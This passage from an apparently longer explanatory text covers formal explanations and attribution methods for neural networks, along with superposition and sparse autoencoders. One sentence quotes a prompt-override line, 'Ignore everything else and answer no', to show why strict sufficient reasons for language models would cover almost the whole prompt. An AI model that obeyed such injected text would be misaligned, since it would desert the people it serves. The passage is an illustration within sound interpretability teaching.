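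"Small" also has two meanings. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any input from it breaks the guarantee, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer inputs. In Gallant's unit, with input 3 at −1 and the others at +1, inputs 2, 3 and 4 form a minimal reason because they contribute 9 against 6, and removing any of the three breaks the guarantee. But inputs 1 and 2 also suffice, so the reason with three inputs isn't the smallest.

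### The cost of finding the smallest reason

For a single unit, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find. An algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly they support the decision, then add them to the reason in that order until the remaining inputs can't overturn the decision. For a network with a hidden layer, no such ranking works in general, because the effect of one input depends on the others.

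Barceló and colleagues compare models by how the work of explaining a decision grows with the model's size. In the table, "fast" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no fast method works for every case, unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false. The names in brackets are standard complexity classes.

| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
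|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Can changing at most k inputs change the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| How many completions give the output 1? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

Neither of the two simple models is easier to explain in every respect. A decision tree gives a sufficient reason immediately, because the answers along one path determine the result, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard. For a single unit, finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy, but the counting is hard.

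The problem is hard for networks because they can compute any logical formula. The payment network's second hidden unit computes AND, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are 1. ReLU(1 − x) computes NOT, and every logical formula can be built from AND and NOT. Suppose someone turns a complicated formula into a network and finds an input that gives 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for that 0 only if no input makes the formula true. Computer scientists have looked since the early 1970s for a fast general way to check whether any input makes a formula true, and most believe there is none.

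Finding the smallest reason is harder because it means asking whether there is a set of at most k inputs such that, for all completions, the decision stays the same. Solutions to NP problems, such as a completed sudoku, are easy to check. Here, even checking a proposed set is hard. One completion that changes the decision proves that the set fails, but proving that it succeeds may require ruling out every completion. Problems with this "there is, such that for all" pattern belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and this one is among the hardest at that level.

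Trying every possibility means testing 3ⁿ combinations for n inputs, because each input can be in the set, outside it with the value 0, or outside it with the value 1. For 30 inputs that is about 206 trillion combinations, which would take 57 hours on a computer that tested a billion per second. For 60 inputs it would take more than a trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding small sufficient reasons is hard even for networks with one hidden layer. Greater depth may still add to the difficulty. In a finer analysis of the third question in the table, Barceló and colleagues showed, under further assumptions, that the question is strictly harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

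### Circuits, groups of models and approximate reasons

Researchers ask similar questions about circuits, small sets of units inside a network that carry out part of its computation. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if, run alone, it gives the same output as the whole network. A circuit can match the network on the cases a researcher tested and still fail on others. In the payment network, the first hidden unit is a sufficient circuit for an order without an invoice, because h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0, and deleting h₂ leaves the output at 1. But with both documents on file, the network without h₂ outputs 2 instead of 0.

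The two versions also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a small circuit exists for one known input is NP-complete, though running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as does finding a smallest sufficient reason. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that for many of these problems, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation.

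They do offer a weaker goal that is fast to reach, which is to find a circuit with at least one essential unit. If you delete units one at a time, the output is right at the start and, in the usual case, wrong once every unit is gone, so some deletion must be the first to break it. The units present just before that deletion form a working circuit that fails without the deleted unit, though many of its other units may be superfluous. The researchers suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, often find circuits of this weaker kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims instead for automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

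Simple models can also become hard to explain when they are combined in an ensemble, a group of models that vote on a decision. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for several kinds of explanation, an ensemble of just two linear models is hard to explain, while an ensemble of a few decision trees is not.

Two tests that are each easy to satisfy can be hard to satisfy together. Suppose one linear model tests whether a chosen group of invoices adds up to at least 10,000 euros, and another tests whether it adds up to at most 10,000. Finding a group that passes one of the tests is easy, but a group that passes both must add up to exactly 10,000 euros, and no known method for finding such a group stays fast as the list and the amounts grow.

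Reasons can often be shorter if they only have to hold nearly always. A set of inputs is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ, say 95 percent, when the other inputs vary at random. But adding an input to the set can lower this probability. Consider a network that flags only orders without an invoice, and a payment that passes because it has both documents. If all four combinations are equally likely, the payment passes 75 percent of the time when neither input is fixed. Fixing only the order lowers this to 50 percent, while fixing only the invoice raises it to 100 percent. A program that removes inputs one at a time can therefore stop too early, since a set that falls below δ may contain a smaller one that reaches it.

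Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that, under the usual conjectures, no fast method can guarantee a δ-sufficient reason for a single decision within any bounded factor of the smallest size. For a whole model, however, a fast method can use a fixed set of data to find a minimal set of inputs that settles the decision with high probability on average, even if the model is a neural network. A bank could use this to learn that income and missed payments usually settle its decisions. But a refused applicant wants the reason for her own refusal, which is the harder problem of explaining a single decision.

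### What the worst case shows about trained networks

These hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method explains every possible network, including networks built to encode a difficult puzzle. Barceló and colleagues name this worst-case focus as a limitation of their work. Chip designers routinely solve logic problems with huge numbers of variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete, because the problems they meet have helpful structure. Trained networks might also have such structure.

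Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods for finding circuits often give inconsistent or unfaithful results. This evidence is rather indirect, since a poor method can fail even on an easy problem.

A strict sufficient reason has to hold even for absurd completions, such as an applicant aged 20 who has lived at the same address for 30 years. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies explanations that need to hold only for inputs a second model accepts as realistic. For neural networks, this restriction leaves the problem in the same complexity class, but it can make an explanation shorter and more sensible.

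Computational complexity hardly matters for small models. A loan model with 13 yes-or-no inputs has only 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, combinations of a set of fixed inputs and values for the rest. An ordinary computer can check them all very quickly, so a bank with such a model can't use complexity as an excuse for not finding the smallest sufficient reason.

### What verification tools can prove

For networks larger than these small models but smaller than the largest ones, researchers use verifiers, programs that prove statements about a network for a whole range of inputs at once. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three inputs, (0, 1, 1), and two classes. The network chooses the second class because it scores that class 46 and the first 15. To test whether inputs 2 and 3 are a sufficient reason for this choice, the verifier keeps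 them at 1 and lets input 1 take any value from 0 to 1. The first score then stays between 15 and 22, and the second between 46 and 55. The second class always scores higher, so the two inputs are a sufficient reason.

To find a minimal reason, a program starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time, using a verifier to check each time that the decision is still certain. An image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 of these checks, and each is an NP-complete problem in general. To save time, Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike, producing a smaller network whose output is a range that includes the original's output. Any reason that suffices for the smaller network provably suffices for the original. If the program can't confirm a reason on the smaller network, it restores some of the detail and tries again. Bassan and colleagues report that this method finds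 smaller explanations in less time than earlier verification methods.

They also found that faster methods that give no proof mostly returned insufficient sets. Some of these methods test a set on random completions, which easily miss rare exceptions. If one completion in a million changes the decision, 10,000 random tests have about a 99 percent chance of missing it.

In most recent work, the proofs let the remaining inputs vary only slightly around their original values, which changes what the proofs mean. Suppose the payment network sends a payment to review when its output is above one half, and both scanner scores are 1. If each score can fall by at most 0.1, the output never rises above 0.2, so the payment always passes. The empty set is now a sufficient reason, although both documents were needed without the restriction. The proof correctly shows that small scanning errors wouldn't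 change the decision, but it doesn't explain to the clerk why the payment passed. Readers of such an explanation need to know how far the other inputs were allowed to vary.

Bassan and colleagues describe scaling to larger networks as a major challenge, and language models are far larger than the networks these methods were designed for. Even a perfect verifier might not help much with language models. If most of a prompt is free to vary, one way of filling it in will include an instruction such as "Ignore everything else and answer no". A strict sufficient reason for the answer "yes" would therefore probably have to fix almost the whole prompt, much as the payment network's reason has to include both documents.

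## Dividing the credit for an output among the inputs

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision, so it takes a lot of computation to find and is sometimes as long as the input itself. An attribution instead scores each input by how much it contributed to one output, without guaranteeing the decision. For example, a loan officer might see +5 beside an applicant's income and −10 beside her missed payment. Researchers have defined "contributed" in several exact ways, and the same input to the same network can get a different score under each definition.

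### Four formulas and a fitted line

Let f be the network, x the input to explain, and xᵢ one of its values. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and everything else stays fixed:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x

Backpropagation, which training uses to adjust the weights, can also compute this rate for every input at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used backpropagation to give each pixel of a picture a score. The scores form a saliency map, an image that shows which pixels the network's answer is most sensitive to.

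Occlusion removes one input and measures the difference:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the background, by moving a grey square across the picture and watching the classifier's output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from a baseline, an input chosen for comparison, and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets the change in output that occurs when it switches. That change depends on the sequence, so the score is the average over all sequences. With n inputs,

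scoreᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of the other inputs, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of sequences in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into SHAP, a widely used method. SHAP replaces the single baseline with an average over the data, so f(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so the average can include unrealistic combinations of values.

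Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x and adds up the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated gradients corrects a weakness of the plain gradient, which can be 0 even for an input that the output depends on. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x were set to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 1.

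*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input, for instance with random words deleted. LIME then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and uses the weights in that sum as scores.

### A payment with both documents

Consider the payment network when both documents are on file. The output is 0 and the payment passes.

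Here x₁ + x₂ is 2, and in this region the network computes 2 − x₁ − x₂, so the gradient is −1 for each document. Occlusion gives the same scores, because removing either document raises the output from 0 to 1, and 0 − 1 = −1.

Shapley values average each input's effect over the two sequences in which the inputs can switch from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the order switches first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets +1, and the invoice then lowers the output to 0 and gets −1. The scores are reversed in the other sequence, so each document averages 0. With integrated gradients, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. Each has a gradient of +1 for the first half of the path and −1 for the second half, so each again gets 0.

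If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a payment with an order and no invoice, the order gets 0 because it is the same in both payments. The invoice gets the entire change in the output from 1 to 0, which is −1.

| Method | Comparison | Order | Invoice | What a clerk can learn from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A slightly different scan | −1 | −1 | Whether a little blur would push the payment towards review |
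| Occlusion | The same payment without one document | −1 | −1 | Whether the payment would still pass if that document were missing |
| Shapley values | No documents | 0 | 0 | How the two documents share the difference from a salary payment |
| Integrated gradients | No documents | 0 | 0 | The same, if both documents appear gradually and together |
| Shapley values | An order only | 0 | −1 | Why this payment passed when one with only an order would not |
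| SHAP | The average of all four cases, equally common | −¼ | −¼ | How the documents share the difference from an average payment |

LIME can give each document any score between 0 and −1, depending on how quickly it reduces the weight of altered copies as more documents are removed. If a copy missing one document counts half as much as the original, and a copy missing both counts a quarter as much, each document gets a score of −⅓.

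All these scores are correct, and they differ because each describes a different comparison. The baseline works like the foil in Miller's account of why-questions, in that changing it changes the right answer. A clerk who sees a zero beside both documents and isn't told the baseline could easily conclude that the documents were irrelevant.

The simplest explanation is that the payment passed because the documents match, but none of the scores represents this. Matching is a relation between two inputs, and an attribution gives a number to each input but none to the relation. Lundberg and Lee describe this family of explanations as a sum, φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂, where each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if not. No such sum can match all four rows of the network's table, for the same reason that no single unit can compute "exclusive or".

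Adding a term for the pair would solve the problem here, since x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the correct output in all four cases. But a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more tokens at once.

The scores also don't show how the network computes its answer. The second payment network, which compares the documents instead of counting them, has the same occlusion scores and Shapley values, because both methods use only the outputs for yes-or-no inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue, and one of their axioms requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, however differently they work inside. An attribution that satisfies the axiom can be faithful to what a network does, but finding the network's internal steps requires another method.

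### Scores that add up

Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete, which means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

The scores above add up to 0 when measured from (0, 0) and to −1 when measured from (1, 0), as they should. The gradient and occlusion scores add up to −2, which isn't the difference between any two outputs in the payment network's table.

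Completeness is useful when the output is a quantity that people want to divide, such as an insurance premium. It also works well for the bank's loan formula. Lundberg and Lee show that for a weighted sum of independent inputs, SHAP gives each input its weight times the difference between its value and the average. The refused applicant's scores are therefore her shortfalls against the average applicant, which add up to 25 points. American lenders may already choose their principal reasons by this calculation, so SHAP does not give them a new method for such a formula.

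When inputs interact, there are many ways to divide the credit so that the scores add up. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when a change to the model maintains or increases that input's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues used other axioms to argue for integrated gradients. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), other researchers later found counterexamples to the 2017 claims that integrated gradients was uniquely determined by such axioms. The paper proposes four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

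Integrated gradients and Shapley values can each satisfy their own axioms and still disagree. Suppose f is the number of pairs that can be made from a collection of left and right shoes, which is the smaller of the two counts. With one left shoe, three right shoes and a baseline of no shoes, integrated gradients assigns all the credit for the single pair to the scarcer left shoe, while Shapley values split it equally between left and right. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function and admit that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective".

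Completeness can also mislead people about what to change. Suppose the scanner gives both documents a confidence of 0.9. The payment network's output is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and from the baseline (0, 0) both methods give each document +0.1. These scores are positive because the output rises over most of the path from 0 to 0.9. But the gradient at 0.9 is −1, so a clearer scan would lower the output, even though someone might infer from the positive scores that it would raise it further.

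### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that any complete and linear method, such as SHAP or integrated gradients, can make this kind of mistake. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone.

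The theorem concerns someone who sees the scores for one input and wants to infer how the model behaves when that input changes within some distance of its present value. It has two assumptions about the setting:

- The input varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The possible models include those that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow simple straight pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

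Two small models show why the result follows. Model A is f(x) = x, and model B is f(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ¾), which rises to 1.5 at x = ¾ and then falls. Both give 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. A complete method must credit the only input with the full change in output, so x gets a score of 1 in both models. But near x = 1, raising x increases A's output and lowers B's, so a user can't tell from the score which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair exists for any two behaviours a user might want to distinguish and for any value of the score.

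In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" applies to any rule for drawing conclusions from the scores, such as "if the score for income is positive, conclude that a higher income raises the output". The phrase refers to two rates, how often the rule is right when the output does rise and how often it is right when the output falls, each taken for the model in the class on which the rule does worst. For any rule, these rates add up to at most 1, which is also what tossing a coin and ignoring the model gets (½ + ½). The theorem therefore implies that a bank can't be sure from the scores alone that SHAP is right about its model. It doesn't imply that SHAP is wrong about that model half the time.

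The result matters because people do draw these inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. In the payment network, both documents get zero credit when the baseline is (0, 0), even though removing either one changes the decision.

A worst case might never occur in practice, since training could favour models for which the scores are a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME did much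 better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The results for tables count more against the methods, because the image tests used scores for individual pixels, which few users care about.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour the usual methods recover exactly, or to incomplete methods such as the gradient, which reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change matters. It also doesn't cover the original payment network, whose inputs are only yes or no. The theorem is consistent with completeness, since the scores still correctly divide the difference from the baseline.

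The simplest alternative, changing the input and running the model again, is still available. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether any of ten inputs matters, if the output can't change faster than the inputs do. The check would raise no false alarms and find over 90 percent of real effects. For a loan model, this takes very little time. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to vary together, so the method is impractical for whole pictures or long texts.

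### Random weights and conflicting scores

Long before the theorem, researchers had judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. For the random-weight test described in the first section, they randomised the layers of image classifiers, including Inception v3, one after another, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the originals after each step. In a second test, they trained new networks to more than 95 percent accuracy on training pictures with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, so a good map should look different from that of a properly trained network.

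The plain gradient and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last layers of an image network, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. An engineer therefore couldn't rely on these maps to find faults in a network.

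Integrated gradients maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the rank correlation between the old and new scores (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) fell to about zero almost at once when it took account of plus and minus signs. The bird remains visible because the formula multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the picture shows through.

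*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the task. It tested networks trained to classify only one of two objects in each picture. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. Passing or failing is therefore evidence about a method only on the kind of task tested. The original failure still shows that a convincing map can be almost independent of the network.

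Users who try several methods often get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One remembered a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

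Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on eight models and four data sets. On news articles, they looked at the 11 words each method scored highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of these words had the same rank in both lists. The methods disagreed less on tables with few inputs, and LIME and SHAP agreed closely on pictures when both scored large patches instead of pixels.

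The gradient agreed with a smoothed version of itself, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. This pattern suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measure different things. They also disagree on the payment network, where both are right. More worryingly, in 86 percent of responses to a separate survey, users dealt with disagreement by applying an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

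*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between them, but agreement between two methods doesn't show that either answers the user's question.

Retraining the model can also change the scores. Suppose a bank's data include salary and income tax, which rise and fall together. One training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on tax. A faithful ranking of the inputs must then differ between the two models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, similarly report that classifiers of comparable accuracy can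 produce substantially different rankings from the same data.

### When the inputs are tokens

Most of these methods date from a time when the usual inputs were table columns or pixels. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that researchers have adapted them poorly to language models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the methods, lists the decisions and obstacles involved. The output could be the next token, a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct. The inputs could be tokens, sentences or entire documents. If the prompt contains worked examples, the user may want to know which example influenced the answer. According to the survey, integrated gradients requires too much computation for a model with a trillion weights, because it needs many passes through the network. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible, since 1,000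 tokens have more than 10^300 subsets.

It is also unclear what the absence of a word should mean. A pixel can be set to black to represent its absence, but removing a word may make the sentence ungrammatical, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes two approaches in its tests on six language models. Occlusion masks or replaces a token and measures the change in the probability of a fixed response, while ReAgent substitutes plausible alternatives. With ReAgent, the score for "Paris" in a question about hotels depends on whether the substitute is "Rome" or "Lagos", so the substitute is itself a choice of baseline.

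Removal tests can also fail to detect a passage's influence. Suppose a prompt includes a biography of Marie Curie and the model has to say where she was born. Deleting the sentence about Warsaw may change nothing, because the model also learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited its removal tests on biographies. Similarly, if the prompt gives the birthplace twice and either mention is enough, occlusion gives both mentions a score of zero. Shapley values give each half the credit, which is more useful to someone who wants to know where the information came from.

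Some methods add biases of their own. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined six methods on two text classifiers and found that integrated gradients tended to give full stops higher scores than commas, although it treated different positions in the text more evenly than the plain gradient did. A user who sees a high score for a full stop can't tell whether it reflects the classifier or the method.

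The tests that compare methods need similar care. Some keep each token with a probability equal to its score and check how well the model still performs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and may win for that reason. If one method keeps 80 tokens out of 100 and another keeps 40, the first has an advantage even if it chose its tokens at random. The paper proposes holding the amount of retained information equal across methods.

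Newer methods try to account for how language models work. A model that reasons in steps may take its final answer from a line it has just written, so the question's tokens get little direct credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) passes the credit back through the generated text to the prompt. On two sets of questions, with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of about 8 billion weights, this improved all 40 test results, by 11 percent on average. The tests measured the effect of removing tokens, so they show that the new scores predict that effect better than the old ones did, but not how the model reasoned.

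*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains a model's wrong token by comparing it with a foil, an alternative token named by the user. The method divides the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens among the tokens of the prompt. If the model wrote "Lyon" and should have written "Paris", words that made some French city likely can cancel out, leaving the words that favoured Lyon.

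### Fixing the question in advance

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this criticism and still argue that the scores are useful for narrow questions. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably have failed on messages from elsewhere, and nobody could have seen this from its accuracy alone.

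This finding doesn't depend on the exact scores. LIME only had to point the researchers to "Posting", and they could then count the word in the data. The defence also holds against Rudin's objection that an imitation must sometimes be wrong, because an engineer who follows a wrong lead loses some time but finds the error by counting. A refused applicant usually can't make such a check, so an attribution is much less reliable as the final explanation in her letter.

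Some questions are also narrow enough for the scores alone to answer. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses Shapley values to find which tokens in a supplied text support an answer, which helps a reader check a quotation or a date. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes, such as masking tokens, and a stated margin of error. The scores must predict the effects of those changes within the margin, and the model must have encountered such changes in training. The second condition excludes masking tests on a model that was never trained on masked prompts, since the output might change merely because the input is unfamiliar.

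Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task first, but add that a user who has done so may not need an attribution method. If the clerk wants to know whether a payment would pass without its invoice, one extra run of the network will answer the question. Attribution is more useful for a prompt of several thousand tokens, where nobody knows which changes to try. An engineer can compute the gradient for every token in one backward pass, then test the 20 tokens with the highest gradients by replacing them. Replacing only one mention at a time will miss a fact that the prompt states twice, so the tests should also replace some groups of tokens together.

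## What the numbers inside a network stand for

Attribution connects a network's inputs to its output but doesn't show what the network computes in between. To find that out, researchers study the network's hidden units, often called neurons, and try to work out what each one responds to. If every neuron had one recognisable meaning, an explanation facility could list the meanings of the active neurons, and a user would at least know what the network had detected.

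### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise objects in photographs. To learn what one of its neurons responds to, researchers collect the pictures that activate it most strongly, or adjust an artificial picture to activate it as strongly as possible. Many neurons respond to a clearly identifiable feature, such as a curve at a certain angle or the head of a dog.

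In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that neuron 55 in layer 4e, one of the later layers, responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", a description that *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes. They called neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things polysemantic.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If an explanation facility printed this list whenever the neuron was active, the user would not know which of the four had activated it.

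### Five features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed an explanation that most of the field accepted. Features are the properties of the input that a network represents internally. The network can represent a feature as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activations across several neurons, instead of giving it a neuron of its own. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by using directions that overlap.

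Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Treat their activations, which may be negative here, as the coordinates of a point on a flat sheet. Five features can then share the two neurons if each one gets a corner of a regular pentagon:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (0.309, 0.951)
- Feature 3: (−0.809, 0.588)
- Feature 4: (−0.809, −0.588)
- Feature 5: (0.309, −0.951)

The first neuron has a positive activation for features 1, 2 and 5. If these were cat faces, car fronts and Korean text, anyone who studied that neuron alone would call it polysemantic.

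When several features are present, the network adds their corners together to get a point a. To check whether a particular feature is present, the next layer computes

readout = ReLU(a · d − 0.309)

where d is that feature's corner. The dot product a · d multiplies the first coordinates together, multiplies the second coordinates together, and adds the two results. For a corner with itself it is 1, for a corner with either neighbour it is 0.309, and for a corner with either of the other two it is −0.809. Subtracting 0.309 therefore cancels the neighbours, and the ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero.

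| Features present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer correctly detects a single feature or two neighbouring ones. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, they add up to the point (0.191, 0.588), which lies in the direction of feature 2. The layer then detects only feature 2, even though it is absent.

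How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Some pair of non-neighbouring features then occurs together in about one input in 2,000. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and dropped the other three, it would miss a feature in about 3 percent of inputs, so overlap is clearly better here. But if each feature were present in half of all inputs, the pentagon would give the wrong set of features half the time.

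Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learned such arrangements in training. When the features were common, their network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was present only 10 percent of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Most things a language model has to represent are much rarer than that, since few sentences mention Korean grammar or the fronts of cars, so it seemed reasonable to expect a lot of superposition in real models.

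However, a polysemantic neuron is only weak evidence of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary on this point by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. Suppose one neuron computes order + invoice and another computes order − invoice. Both neurons respond to both documents, but there are no more features than neurons. The order is exactly half the sum of the two activations, and the invoice is exactly half the difference. The neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions are diagonal to the neuron axes.

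### Learning a dictionary of features

If networks do use superposition, researchers need to find the directions without knowing in advance what the features are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which De Santis and colleagues used to find concepts for their bottleneck model. It rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

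â = W₂f + b₂

The first step turns the activations a into a much longer list of feature strengths f. The second multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to produce â, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures the approximation error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original numbers. After training, people or language models name each feature based on the texts that activate it.

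*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect this to work. It combines results on when trained networks recover the features behind their data with compressed sensing, the mathematics of reconstructing a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. The method depends on few features being present at once. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the pentagon's five directions, and an input has features 1 and 3, each at strength 1. Their sum is the point (0.191, 0.588), which is also feature 2 at strength 0.618. The penalty is lower for a total strength of 0.618 than for 2, so the autoencoder outputs feature 2. This is wrong about the input, although it matches what the network's next layer recovers from the same point.

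Early results were encouraging. In 2023, Anthropic researchers applied the method to a model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including one for God. The company then found millions in Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* reported in 2024 that one of them represented unsafe code. Claude wrote code with a security flaw when researchers boosted this feature and harmless code when they suppressed it. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Claude kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge where it was irrelevant while researchers boosted the feature that represented it.

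These experiments are better evidence than a list of example texts because they show that the direction affects what Claude writes. But a direction halfway between those for "bridge" and "San Francisco" would probably affect it too, so the experiments don't show that the network uses this particular direction as a unit.

### Whether the features belong to the network

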